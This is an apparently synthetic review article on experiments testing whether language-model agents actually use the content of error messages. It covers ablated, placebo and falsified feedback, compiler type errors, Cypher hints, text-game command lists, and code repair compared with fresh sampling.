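# Do AI agents use what error messages say? Experiments that remove, degrade or falsify feedback

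## What it means for an agent to use an error message

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It writes a request to run a tool, reads the result, and chooses its next action. The tools may search a database, edit a file, run a program or place an order. A separate program called the harness runs the tool calls and adds their results to the transcript, a running record of the agent's actions and their results. The model reads the transcript before every new action. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the first action until the agent succeeds, stops or runs out of steps.

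An agent's actions often fail, for example because a file is missing, a service is down or an argument has the wrong format. The environment then usually returns some error feedback, which can be anything from a bare notice to a full diagnosis, and the agent takes a fallback action, which means it tries something else, repeats the failed action or stops. A sensible fallback action doesn't show that the agent used the feedback, because an agent can respond sensibly to an error without using the message. Testing whether it used the message takes an experiment in which the failure stays the same and only the message changes.

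### A refused call

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives a simple example. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard through which outside services offer tools to a model.) An agent logged in to a support-ticket service earlier in the conversation, and the login details are still in the transcript, but the session has expired. When the agent calls the tool `create_ticket`, the service returns an error, which the harness adds to the transcript. To recover, the agent has to call `ticket_login` with the old details and then call `create_ticket` again.

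Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the loop in one line:

C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

Here C(t) is the context the model reads at step t, a(t) is the action it takes, o(t) is the observation that comes back, and ⊕ means "add to the end of the transcript". In this formula, a failure is an observation like any other, and the model receives it as more text, with no separate signal. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) uses the term "decision step" for the first request to the model that contains a failed result. Most experiments in this area study what happens at that step.

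An error message can contain three kinds of information: the fact that the action failed ("Operation failed."), the cause ("no authenticated session exists"), and a next step ("Call ticket_login first."). Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers and found that nearly all include a cause, while 949 also include a next step.

An error message that states a cause may lead to the same action as one that states the next step, but it requires the agent to make an inference. An agent that reads "no authenticated session exists" has to connect that cause with something it knows about its tools to choose the login tool, whereas an agent that reads "Call ticket_login first." only has to follow the instruction.

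The right response to a failure also depends on the kind of error. Woo and colleagues sort errors by what the agent should do next. After a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, it should make the same call again if repeating it is safe. After an error that names a bad value, it should correct the value. After a refusal it cannot overcome, it should stop and tell the user. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single correct response. So an agent that repeats a failed call may still have read the message.

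### Changing the message

Researchers have altered error feedback in several ways, and each way tests something slightly different.

Experimenters can shorten a message by removing one part and keeping everything else fixed, to see what effect that part had. They call this an ablation. They might remove the next step from the login refusal, then the cause, leaving only the notice that the login was refused.

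A placebo message has the shape of feedback but no information about the failure. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used placebos with small models that repair Python programs. In one condition, the model sees its failed program and facts from running it. In the placebo condition, generic bullet points replace the facts, while the program, instruction, template and number of bullets stay the same. A control with no feedback would not be enough, because extra text and formatting can change what a model writes, whatever the text is about. However, İşcan did not match the two conditions on exact length, vocabulary or density of numbers.

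An error message with wrong advice keeps the true cause but replaces the next step with a bad one. For the expired login, Xu and Wu tried "Call close_ticket first.", which names a tool the agent has but does not need. They also tried a terminal command, which the agent cannot run because it has no terminal.

Silence removes the announcement. The call fails, yet the result looks normal, so the agent faces a silent failure where it would otherwise have faced an explicit one. With a reversed outcome the feedback goes further and reports success for a call that failed, or failure for a call that worked. Wrong advice and reversed outcomes are both falsified feedback, meaning feedback that gives a wrong outcome, cause or remedy. (Woo and colleagues do something different again: they keep the wording of the error and move it to another part of the conversation.)

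### Sensitivity

What would it mean, exactly, for the next action to depend on the message? Let h be the transcript up to and including the failed call, and let m and m′ be two messages that could follow it. The model gives each possible next action a some probability, P(a | h, m) under one message and P(a | h, m′) under the other. The agent's sensitivity to the change of message is the total variation distance between these two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

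S(m, m′) = ½ Σ |P(a | h, m) − P(a | h, m′)|, summed over all actions a

A sensitivity of 0 means that changing the message made no difference to the next action. A sensitivity of 1 means that the agent never does under one message what it does under the other. Sensitivity also equals the largest difference in the probability of any action or group of actions between the two messages, so a value of 0.3 means that some action or group of actions became 30 percentage points more likely.

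Holding h fixed is essential because, in ordinary use, agents that receive detailed messages have often hit different failures from agents that receive terse ones. The difference in what they do next may therefore come from the failures rather than the messages.

Here is the expired login again, with three possible messages. The numbers are invented.

| Next action | "Operation failed." | Cause statement | Cause plus a terminal command |
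|---|---|---|---|
| Log in again | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Repeat the refused call | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Call some other tool | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tell the user and stop | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Going from the bare notice to the cause statement, the absolute differences are 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. They add up to 1.00, and the sensitivity is half of that, 0.50. Adding the terminal command to the cause gives differences of 0.60, 0.05, 0 and 0.65, for a sensitivity of 0.65. The second change shifts the agent's behaviour more than the first, but away from the repair. Total variation distance measures only the size of a shift, not whether it is an improvement.

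Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) come close to the definition in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*. They replayed retail customer-service tasks up to a chosen tool call, changed only what that call returned, and computed the probability of each of 17 next actions (16 tools, plus a reply to the user) directly from the open model Qwen3-8B. They summarised these probabilities with other statistics, but total variation distance can be computed from the same probabilities. Their 17 actions are tool names without arguments, so looking up the same order twice counts as the same action as looking up a different order. Any figure for sensitivity depends on how actions are defined. With an unaltered result, the model also put nearly all the probability on one action in 31 of the 53 cases, and the sensitivity of such a model will often be close to the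 minimum or maximum.

Measuring a message's effect is harder for researchers who have no access to the model's internals. Some programming interfaces return scores that could be converted to probabilities, but *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) warns that these scores are often unreliable. Researchers can instead sample the agent's actions. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) drew 16 next actions from each of two versions of a transcript and measured the distance between the two sets, treating tool calls with similar wording as close together. They then shuffled the 32 actions between the sets 2,000 times to see how large a distance chance alone would produce. A check like this is necessary because, if an agent chose between two actions by coin flip, two sets of 16 samples would differ by about 0.14 on average even with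 the message unchanged.

Gumaan compares the log-probability of a single action, the call that just failed, when the next line of the transcript reports failure, merely acknowledges the call, or reports success. If the model does not use the report at all, the value will be the same under failure and success. But an unchanged value does not establish that the model ignores the report, since the probabilities of other actions could still shift.

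Ablation alone can also understate how much an agent uses a message. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) show this in *The Default Trap*, using plans instead of error messages. They gave customer-service agents a plan that put one of two useful records, A or B, first. On retail tasks, one model chose A in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. The plan strongly influenced the agent's choice, but deleting the A-first version changed the figure by only 6 points because the agent usually chose A anyway.

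An error message can agree with an agent's habits in the same way, which is a good reason to replace advice as well as remove it. The habits are not very stable. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of the records, the rate at which models chose A without a plan fell by 63 to 98 points, depending on the model and the type of task.

### Recovery, and what it misses

Most studies measure recovery rather than sensitivity. Recovery is whether the agent reaches the correct end state after the failure. Studies use this measure because the environment can score it automatically, no one has to decide which actions count as the same, and people who build agents mostly want to know whether the agent finished the task.

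Recovery, however, also depends on everything that happens after the next action. In the invented example, if every agent that repeats the refused call logs in after the second refusal, and those that call some other tool or stop never recover, then recovery is 70% after the bare notice (0.20 plus 0.50) and 80% after the cause statement (0.70 plus 0.10). Recovery differs by only 10 points, even though the sensitivity is 0.50.

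*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an agent had run a program and received an error. When the error text stayed in the transcript, the agent went straight to editing the file in all nine runs. When the experimenters hid the text, the agent ran another command in all nine runs and got the same error again. Hiding the text completely changed the agent's next action, but the agent recovered the information in one extra step, so a final score might easily not show the difference.

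Zeng and colleagues measured outcomes and next actions separately, but they deleted passages of the agent's own reasoning rather than error feedback. On one benchmark of tool-use tasks, deleting passages that a judge model had marked as wasteful before the agent's third turn kept the success rate at 74.2%, with two tasks changing from success to failure and two from failure to success. Deleting such passages still detectably changed the next action on 10.5% of turns, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

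Recovery rates can also understate how much agents use a message. When a service refused a call because of a rate limit (too many requests in a short time), Xu and Wu's agents recovered in 59% of trials after a bare error notice and in 5% after a statement of the cause. The agents given the cause nearly always stopped, which is a reasonable response to a rate limit. But the test environment would accept the same call again at once, so agents that acted on the message scored lower than agents that simply tried again.

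### A score that asks for the right change

The causal sensitivity score falls between these two measures, one of which does not capture direction and the other the next action. Turk (2026) developed it in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* for models that recommend cancer treatment. Turk took 224 cases prepared for tumour boards, the panels of specialists who agree on a patient's treatment, and altered a fact in the record. One alteration changes a tumour from positive to negative for the protein HER2. Before running any model, Turk wrote down how the recommendations should change; in this case, every drug that targets HER2 should disappear. A judge model then compares the recommendations before and after the alteration. It gives 1 for the correct change, 0.5 for a partial change or for only acknowledging the new fact, and 0 for no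 change.

Six models ranked quite differently on this causal sensitivity score than on a conventional score that counts overlap with the specialists' recommendations. Grok 4.20 ranked last on overlap but first on causal sensitivity, while GPT-5 ranked first on overlap and fourth on causal sensitivity. Six models are too few to establish a general relation between the two scores, but these cases show that a model can give good answers without responding much to the facts it is given.

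Turk also tested agents that had to fetch the record section by section with a tool, so the altered facts arrived as tool results. These tests changed only the patient's surgical history. Five of the six models scored higher than when they were given the record directly. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.05 although it retrieved the same sections as the others, so getting the information into the transcript was evidently not enough for the model to use it.

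The surgery results need some care, though, because medical annotators judged 29 of the 49 surgery cases they checked to be incoherent. Turk reports that the low surgery scores persist among the coherent cases. One known problem is that an alteration can change one part of the record while other parts still imply the original fact. A model that spots the contradiction and sensibly keeps its recommendation scores 0, just like a model that never noticed the change. Experiments with falsified error messages face the same difficulty, since an agent that recognizes a message as false may behave exactly like one that did not read it.

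### Four ways an agent might respond

We can start with four simple hypotheses about what an agent does with an error message. It might ignore the message and choose its fallback action based on the task and its own habits. It might react only to the fact of failure, with a stock response such as retrying, whatever else the message contains. It might follow whatever the text names, such as a tool, a command or a value. Or it might work out what the obstacle is from the text and other evidence, such as earlier results, its list of tools and the call it just made.

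*When the Tool Decides* (2026) similarly examines whether agents that consult a separate prediction model as a tool treat its output as one piece of evidence or simply obey it. It measures how often the agent's final answer agrees with the tool's raw prediction. Because agreement is harmless when the tool is right, the study also measures how much better the agent could have done by choosing well among its available actions on each item.

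The table gives what each hypothesis predicts, compared with an agent that has received a full and accurate message.

| The agent… | Shortening to a bare notice | Placebo that still announces the failure | Wrong advice | Silence | Reversed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores the feedback | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| reacts only to the fact of failure | No change | No change | No change | Carries on as if the call had worked | Carries on after a false success; makes its stock response after a false failure |
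| follows whatever the text names | Loses its direction and falls back on habit | Falls back on habit, or follows anything the filler happens to name | Takes the wrong step, or stops if the step is out of reach | Carries on, since no text names a repair | Accepts the report, even against other evidence |
| works out the obstacle | Changes if the lost information is not available elsewhere; may run a check to find it | Same as for shortening | Rejects the advice if other evidence tells against it | Notices the failure if other results reveal it | Doubts the report if other evidence contradicts it |

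No single manipulation separates all four hypotheses. If shortening a message doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the agent may have ignored the whole message, reacted only to the fact of failure, or already identified the cause from other information. Wrong advice is more informative, but only when the agent has some reason to reject it. Without contrary evidence, even an agent that was trying to understand the obstacle would follow bad advice. The expired-login case includes contrary evidence, because the login tool is in the agent's list and the login details are in its transcript. The hypotheses are also idealised, and one agent may fit different hypotheses on different failures.

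These experiments bear on whether persistence at an obstacle is a sign that an agent is pursuing a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had models build a tower that fell down partway, and they describe trying again as "a natural indication of goal-directedness". For a different test, which counts repeated measurements, they warn that a model can get stuck in a loop of identical outputs, so the count does not separate habit from deliberation. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, distinguish keeping a goal over time from maintaining it against obstacles, and the models they studied did not robustly do the latter. In the psychology that Everitt and colleagues draw on, goal-directed behaviour means selecting actions according to their outcomes. An error message gives information about an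 outcome, so repeated attempts that ignore it are weaker evidence of a goal than attempts that change in response to it. However, an agent can reasonably ignore a message that repeats what it can already see. When the fault lay in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument, Xu and Wu found that recovery stayed within four points of the bare-notice level whatever the message. An agent that does respond to a message may also just be doing what the text says. If it logs in because the message names the login tool, and would have closed the ticket had the message named that instead, it need not have any understanding of the obstacle.

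## Removing detail from compiler errors

Compiler errors are convenient for ablation because a compiler can produce a long or short message about the same fault, and a test suite can score the repair automatically. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) took ten programs in Shplait, a small language in the same family as OCaml, and made six versions of each, with one deliberate type error per version. They varied how much information the agent received about the error and counted how often it repaired the program.

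### One error at four levels of detail

A type is a kind of value, such as an integer (`Int`) or a list of integers (`Listof(Int)`). Shplait programmers can leave out most types because the compiler infers them from how the program uses each value. If the program adds 1 to `x`, then `x` has to be a number. The compiler gives every expression an unknown type, turns each use into an equation between types, and solves the equations one after another. It reports a type error when an equation would make two different types equal. The equation that fails may come from correct code, because a wrong equation may cause no conflict until the compiler combines it with a correct one from elsewhere in the program.

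One of the ten programs implements a search tree, and its function `avl_inorder` lists the tree's keys in order. The correct version uses `append`, which joins two lists. A faulty version uses `cons`, which adds a single item to the front of a list, so one list becomes an item inside the other. The agent learned about this error in one of four ways.

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 8 of 70 tests fail; one of them got `[[], 5]` and expected `[5]` |
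| Types only | The conflicting types, `Int` and `Listof(Int)` |
| One location | The conflicting types, plus `cons` on line 87 |
| Full chain | The conflicting types, plus the expressions behind the conflict: `k` on line 86, `Int` on line 6, `cons` on line 87 and several more |

At the tests-only level, Krishnamurthi and Flatt switched off type checking. Aider, an open-source coding agent, applied each edit, ran the check again and passed the result back to the model. They used the same prompt at every level, telling the model to make a minimal change and warning that the bug might not be at the reported location. A trial ended when the program passed, when the model replied without an edit, after three failed retries, or after ten minutes. They ran ten trials for each of 60 faulty programs at each of four levels, 2,400 in total, with qwen2.5-coder:14b, an open model with 14 billion parameters.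 They then repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, once on the same programs and once on copies with all the original names replaced by meaningless two-letter ones.

| Share of programs repaired | Tests only | Types only | One location | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 33.5% | 41.7% | 47.8% | 52.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.8% | 93.3% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, meaningless names | 62.8% | 54.0% | 65.8% | 69.7% |

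The three levels with type errors report the same failure in different amounts of detail. An agent that ignored the message, or reacted only to the fact of failure, would do equally well at all three. The qwen model repaired 67 more programs out of 600 with the full chain than with the types alone, and its success never fell as detail was added in any of the ten runs. So it used the content of the messages at least some of the time. The averages don't show whether it worked out the fault from the message or just edited the expression the message named.

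### Success on the first edit

When the qwen model succeeded, it was nearly always on the first edit. The median number of turns to success was one at every level, and the mean never exceeded 1.3. Krishnamurthi and Flatt conclude that detail mainly helps the agent form a correct first hypothesis and does little to help it search over several steps. The failed trials fit this reading. With type errors in the feedback, between 37% and 51% of all trials used up their three retries, so the agents kept editing and receiving new messages, almost always without success.

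With tests only, the agents gave up in 23% of trials, compared with 4 to 8% at the other levels. Giving up meant that the model either never produced a usable edit or made some edits and then stopped.

But three retries is a short search, and the pattern doesn't hold for every model and task. On the programs with meaningless names, at least half of Haiku's tests-only trials took two or more turns, but only 37% of all its tests-only trials failed. So at least a fifth of its successes there came after the first turn.

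### Why the effect nearly vanishes on easy tasks

Haiku repaired 92.8% of the original programs with tests only, so it could improve by at most 7.2 points. The full chain raised the repair rate by 2.9 points.

A capable model should also need the message less, because the compiler computes a type error entirely from the program, which the agent also has. The message saves work, but the agent could in principle derive everything in it. The ten programs also implement textbook algorithms with informative names, so a model that can recognize an in-order traversal can spot the wrong `cons` without type inference.

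Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, give a similar account of execution traces, which record the values of a program's variables as it runs. A model without a trace has to simulate the program. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it gets 50 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). A trace lets it look the values up instead, so a trace should help more when the model's own simulation is less reliable.

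The meaningless names test this explanation well because they change only the difficulty, not the model or the faults. Haiku's success fell by between 26 and 39 points, and the gap between the types alone and the full chain grew from 2.4 points to 15.7. The benefit of the full chain therefore depends on how hard the task is for the particular model. Adnan and Kuhn's results support this. They gave Qwen2.5 models of four sizes another try at the problems that each had already failed to repair. Without feedback, fresh attempts repaired 26.2% of the remaining problems for the smallest model and 15.9% for the largest, whose remaining problems were presumably harder. With a trace, the rate stayed between 27% and 32% at every size on the same benchmark.

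Once the original names were gone, Haiku did better with tests alone than with types alone. A likely reason is that a failed test shows the expected result, which gives the agent information about the program's purpose that it can no longer get from the names. In one trial, Haiku recognised Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm despite the renaming and inferred from the test failures that a function should return true or false instead of numbers.

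Haiku 4.5 was already one of Anthropic's cheaper models when the study came out in June 2026, and stronger models would have even less room to improve on programs like these. But a small effect on an easy task doesn't mean that a model has stopped using error messages, as Haiku 4.5's results on the renamed programs show.

### When more detail hurt

The `cons` error above is one of the cases where more detail led to fewer repairs. The qwen model repaired it in 8 of 10 runs with tests only, in all 10 with either the types alone or one location, and in 2 with the full chain. The single location was correct, but the full chain listed it among other expressions that were not at fault.

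In Krishnamurthi and Flatt's results for each faulty program, going from the types alone to the full chain raised the number of successful runs for 28 of the 60 programs, lowered it for 14 and left it unchanged for 18. The gains add up to 118 runs and the losses to 51, which gives the net gain of 67. With only ten runs per program, many of the small changes will be due to chance. But four programs lost six or more successes, and two (faulty versions of a queue and a parser) went from 0 successes to 10.

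Success almost always came on the first edit, so these swings in a program's success rate are roughly the changes in its probability of a correct first edit, and sensitivity must be at least that large. Going from one location to the full chain gives a sensitivity of around 0.8 for the `cons` error and close to 1 for the queue error. The average gain of 11 points therefore combines much larger gains and losses on individual programs.

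Krishnamurthi and Flatt report a highly significant trend across the four levels (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁸), but their test treats ten runs on the same faulty program as ten separate cases. If each program is counted once, there are 28 gains and 14 losses, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 in a simple sign test. The evidence that the full chain would help on new programs is therefore modest.

The longer message may have hurt partly because of the location it reports. In 21 of the 60 programs, this location was 1 to 44 lines away from the injected error. Krishnamurthi and Flatt noticed no obvious relation between this distance and the repair rate, but they chose not to test for one because they hadn't planned to. Still, a pair of mirror-image errors suggests that location can matter. Both errors put a tree where a subtraction needs a number, one on the left of the minus sign and the other on the right.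 The agent repaired them in 9 and 10 runs when the message gave only the types, but in only 1 and 2 runs when it included one location. The experiment includes such pairs because the compiler may report either side of a subtraction, depending on the order in which it works, which could make one error harder to repair than the other. Here, repairs fell sharply for both. The agent may have followed the location to the wrong place, but this is a guess, because Krishnamurthi and Flatt don't analyse the individual cases.

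Long feedback could also be a problem in itself. Adnan and Kuhn compared a trace of one failing test with traces of all the failing tests. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming problems, one trace led to repairs in 299 of 1,014 cases, while all the traces led to repairs in 261.

### Problems with the two shortest messages

The types-only level was supposed to contain no locations. While rechecking their analysis, Krishnamurthi and Flatt found a bug that made this level include one location whenever the next level up included two. So the increase from 41.7% to 47.8% measures the effect of one extra location, which was the first for some programs and the second for others. The experiment probably understates how much a first location helps.

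The tests-only level has a more serious problem, which Krishnamurthi and Flatt point out. It removes the type checker and also replaces one kind of feedback with another, so the 8-point gap between tests only and types only has no single cause. The constant prompt adds to the problem because it told these agents about a type error and how to read its location, though they would never see either. The scoring, by contrast, favored the tests-only agents, whose repairs had to pass only the tests, while other repairs also had to pass the type checker. This extra requirement made little difference, because 854 of the 872 final programs that passed the type checker also passed the tests.

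Even without the confound, there is a reason to expect less from test failures. Adnan and Kuhn describe it with mutual information, I(L; o), which is the number of bits by which an observation o reduces the uncertainty about the faulty line L. For a given program and test,

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

where b is the bare verdict (pass or fail), y is the value the program returned and τ is the full trace of the run. Each observation can be computed from the next, so it can't contain more information. A verdict provides at most one bit, while picking out one of 32 equally likely lines takes five. The Shplait agents saw returned values as well as verdicts, but a failed test still points to a line in the test file, which is the same wherever the fault lies. The inequality only limits what a message could contribute. It doesn't say how much of that a model can use, and a longer message may well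 leave the model with less.

### Database errors and lists of allowed commands

In their review of earlier work, Woo and colleagues cite two other 2026 experiments that seem to disagree about the value of richer feedback.

*What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that translate questions into Cypher, the query language of the graph database Neo4j. The researchers built a system that checks each failed query against the database's schema (the list of record types, links and properties it contains) and has a model write a hint. For example, when a query used `YEAR()`, which exists in SQL but not in Cypher, the hint named the Cypher equivalent. They then replaced the hints with Neo4j's own error text and reran 1,917 failed queries from six models. Results matched the reference answer 20.9% of the time with the hints and 19.9%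 with the raw errors. The hints did better for four models, equally well for one and worse for one.

On the 214 queries for which they had kept full results from both versions, they could rule out a difference in F1 of more than 0.075, but not one of 0.05. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra rows.

Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from detecting the failure and trying again. Their comparison can't show that the content of the error is unimportant, because the raw error has content too, and they acknowledge that they didn't test retries without any error content. The agent could also see the schema in both versions, so the hint mostly stated what it could find by comparing the error with the schema.

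They cite Tomczak (2026), in *CYGNET*, as independent support, but Tomczak's results are more mixed. Five models repaired 98 broken Cypher queries, with up to three attempts each. On average they succeeded on 75.1% with the raw error, 87.6% with a prose explanation of it and 89.0% with the most elaborate prompt. Tomczak attributes these gaps mainly to whether the models replied in the required format, rather than to the quality of their repairs. Between the raw error and the most elaborate prompt, Gemma 4 31B, which had trouble with the format especially often, rose from 44.9% to 82.7%, while the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 92.9% to 94.9%. An error message can evidently raise the success rate without telling the agent more about the error.

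The other experiment found a much larger effect. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested models on 50 small text-adventure games. The model submitted a plan of up to four commands and, if the game rejected a command, could submit a new plan, up to four plans in all. In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The basic message said only that command 1 (counting from 0) was not admissible. A fuller message also gave the rejected command, its exact position and up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point, including `take spork from type 4 chest`. The model put that command in its next plan and won.

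| Games won out of 50 | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic message | 14 | 8 |
| Position and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same plus allowed commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same plus allowed commands, as labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the allowed commands. Pointing more precisely to the failed command did little, and so did the format.

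The two results are compatible if the value of extra detail depends on what the agent can't easily get elsewhere. The Cypher hints restated what the agent could read in the error and the schema. The allowed commands depended on the state of the game partway through a plan, and without the list the agent would have had to guess them, including their exact wording. Type errors fall in between, because the agent could derive everything in them from the program, but a weak model often fails to. The same reasoning applies to the tool errors in Xu and Wu's study whose wording made little difference because the fault was in the agent's own call. But a list of 12 commands in a game that takes two steps to win also nearly gives away the answer, so Ray and Goyal's agents may have been picking a command from the list without understanding why their plan had failed.

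In the games, detail also kept helping after the first retry. On a subset of 15 games, the fullest message's advantage over the basic one with two plans was 20 points for Qwen and 27 points for Llama. With four plans, it grew to 47 points for both models. A new plan can fail at a new place and produce a new list, whereas a second type error often adds little information about the one fault in a Shplait program.

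None of these experiments tests a message that reports only that something is wrong, but *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) does. It repeats an earlier study in which models got one attempt to repair each of 394 faulty Python programs. GPT-4o repaired 57.5% when the prompt contained only a generic request to fix the code, 54.1% with the output of pylint (a tool that checks Python code without running it) and 60.4% with test results. The corresponding figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 62.5%, 55.9% and 66.6%. On 50 Java programs that didn't compile, GPT-4o-mini did best with the compiler's errors, but not significantly better than with the generic request. A model can evidently repair a good deal of code without a diagnosis, so a high repair rate after a detailed message may have little to do with the details. Some researchers add placebo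 controls for this reason.

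## Replacing feedback with a placebo in program repair

Suppose a model writes a program that fails its tests, reads the failed program and an error message, and then writes a program that passes. The message may have helped, but the second attempt could also have succeeded by chance, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The retry prompt was also longer and included the failed program, and either difference could help or hurt.

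In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved more problems with fresh attempts than with feedback on its failed ones. The problems were short Python tasks from a benchmark called MBPP+. The model solved 74.9% of them with up to eight fresh attempts from the original prompt, and 68.8% with up to eight retries that each showed it the failed program and the test output. It solved 56.6% on its first attempt, so feedback appears to add 12 points if the retries are compared only with that attempt.

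Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, found that retries alone also account for much of the improvement in mathematics, linguistics and visual puzzles. They gave open models up to ten attempts at each problem. Without feedback, the extra attempts raised accuracy by 8 to 21 points, depending on the benchmark, which is roughly half of what the models gained with feedback from the best available "teacher" model. Feedback that a model wrote for itself added 0.1 to 6 points to the gain from retrying. Good external feedback added more, although a hint from a stronger model can contain part of a solution as well as a diagnosis.

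### Repair or a fresh start

To be fair, repair should be compared with starting afresh for the same number of attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. When GPT-4 wrote 10 programs and repaired each one once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of writing 20 fresh programs. When it wrote 2 programs and made 10 repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times that of writing 22 fresh programs. Repair worked better when it started from a greater variety of programs.

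Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were bad at explaining their own bugs. They asked human programmers to explain 40 of GPT-4's failed programs and gave GPT-4 those explanations in place of its own. The share of its repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's own explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the humans. So the content of the feedback mattered a good deal, at least when it came from a person who understood the problem.

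Results since then have varied with the model and the problems. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave four models five attempts at each problem in HumanEval, another set of short Python problems. Fresh attempts did better than repair for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%), while repair did as well or better for the other three. But Arimbur turned off random sampling for the repairs and left it on for the fresh attempts, so the feedback was not the only difference.

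In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment with execution traces, repair solved 72 more BigCodeBench cases than the same number of fresh attempts. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, repair solved 22 of 449 and fresh attempts solved 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their explanation is that failures on competition problems more often come from a wrong algorithm or a misread question, in which case the trace accurately records a program built on the wrong idea.

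In all three studies, the repair prompt contained both the failed program and some information about the failure, so comparing repair with a fresh start can't separate the effects of the two.

### Five ways to retry

İşcan separated them using three small code models with 0.5, 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters. The problems came from MBPP+ and HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. Each case paired a model with a problem on which eight earlier programs by that model had all failed the public tests. There were 290 cases, covering 202 problems. Each model then made four new attempts at each of its cases under five conditions.

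| Condition | Failed program in the prompt | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Failed code alone | Yes | None |
| Fresh sampling | No | None |
| Facts alone | No | Up to six public tests that the program failed |
| Code plus facts | Yes | The same failed tests |
| Code plus placebo | Yes | The same number of generic bullet points |

The facts gave concrete inputs and outputs. Every prompt that contained a failed program ended with the instruction "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution."

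A case counted as solved if at least one of the four programs passed all the public tests and a set of hidden tests that no prompt contained. Without the hidden tests, a model could succeed by hard-coding the right answers for the inputs in its prompt.

Comparing code plus facts with code plus placebo separates the effect of the information from the effect of having a list. An automatic check ensured that the placebo bullets contained no function names, tests or problem identifiers. The two prompts had almost the same average length (1,483 and 1,476 characters).

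Test results from an unrelated program would have been a stricter placebo, since they would also have matched the numbers and Python notation in the facts.

The comparison with failed code alone is less controlled, because after the first round the program could differ as well as the text. With failed code alone, the model saw the best program from its own attempts in that condition. In the code-plus-facts and placebo conditions, the program came from the attempts made with facts alone.

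### What each condition solved

İşcan compared the two conditions case by case. The test uses only the discordant pairs, the cases solved under exactly one condition, because cases solved under both or neither don't show which condition is better.

| Comparison | Only the first solved | Only the second solved | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling and failed code alone | 25 | 7 | +18 | 0.0021 |
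| Code plus facts and failed code alone | 21 | 3 | +18 | 0.00042 |
| Code plus facts and code plus placebo | 22 | 7 | +15 | 0.0041 |
| Code plus facts and fresh sampling | 20 | 20 | 0 | Not in the planned tests |

If the two conditions were equally good, each of the 24 discordant cases in the second row would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. At least 21 heads in 24 tosses occur in 2,024 + 276 + 24 + 1 = 2,325 of the 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible sequences, a probability of about 0.00014. İşcan planned three tests, which raises the chance of a false positive, so the Holm correction multiplies this p-value, the smallest, by 3 to get 0.00042. It multiplies the next smallest by 2 and leaves the largest unchanged.

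The totals follow from the differences between conditions. Code plus facts solved 26 cases, 18 more than failed code alone (8) and 15 more than the placebo condition (11). Fresh sampling also solved 18 more than failed code alone, for a total of 26. Facts alone solved 12 cases that fresh sampling missed and missed 23 that it solved, for a total of 26 + 12 − 23 = 15.

The difference between facts and placebo was 5.2% of the cases (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 8.8%, allowing for the same problem appearing under several models). This is evidence that even these small models made some use of the content of the test results.

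The tie with fresh sampling, at 26 cases each, is imprecise. The interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points, which is wide given that each condition solved only 9.0% of the cases. Either condition could be considerably better than the other, so İşcan doesn't claim that they are equivalent.

The two conditions solved mostly different cases, with only six in common. Luck explains most of this difference, so it is weak evidence that repair and fresh sampling suit different problems. İşcan also tested a version of the fresh-sampling prompt that added only the failure instruction. It solved 23 cases, but only eight of these were among the 26 that ordinary fresh sampling had solved, even though the two prompts were nearly the same.

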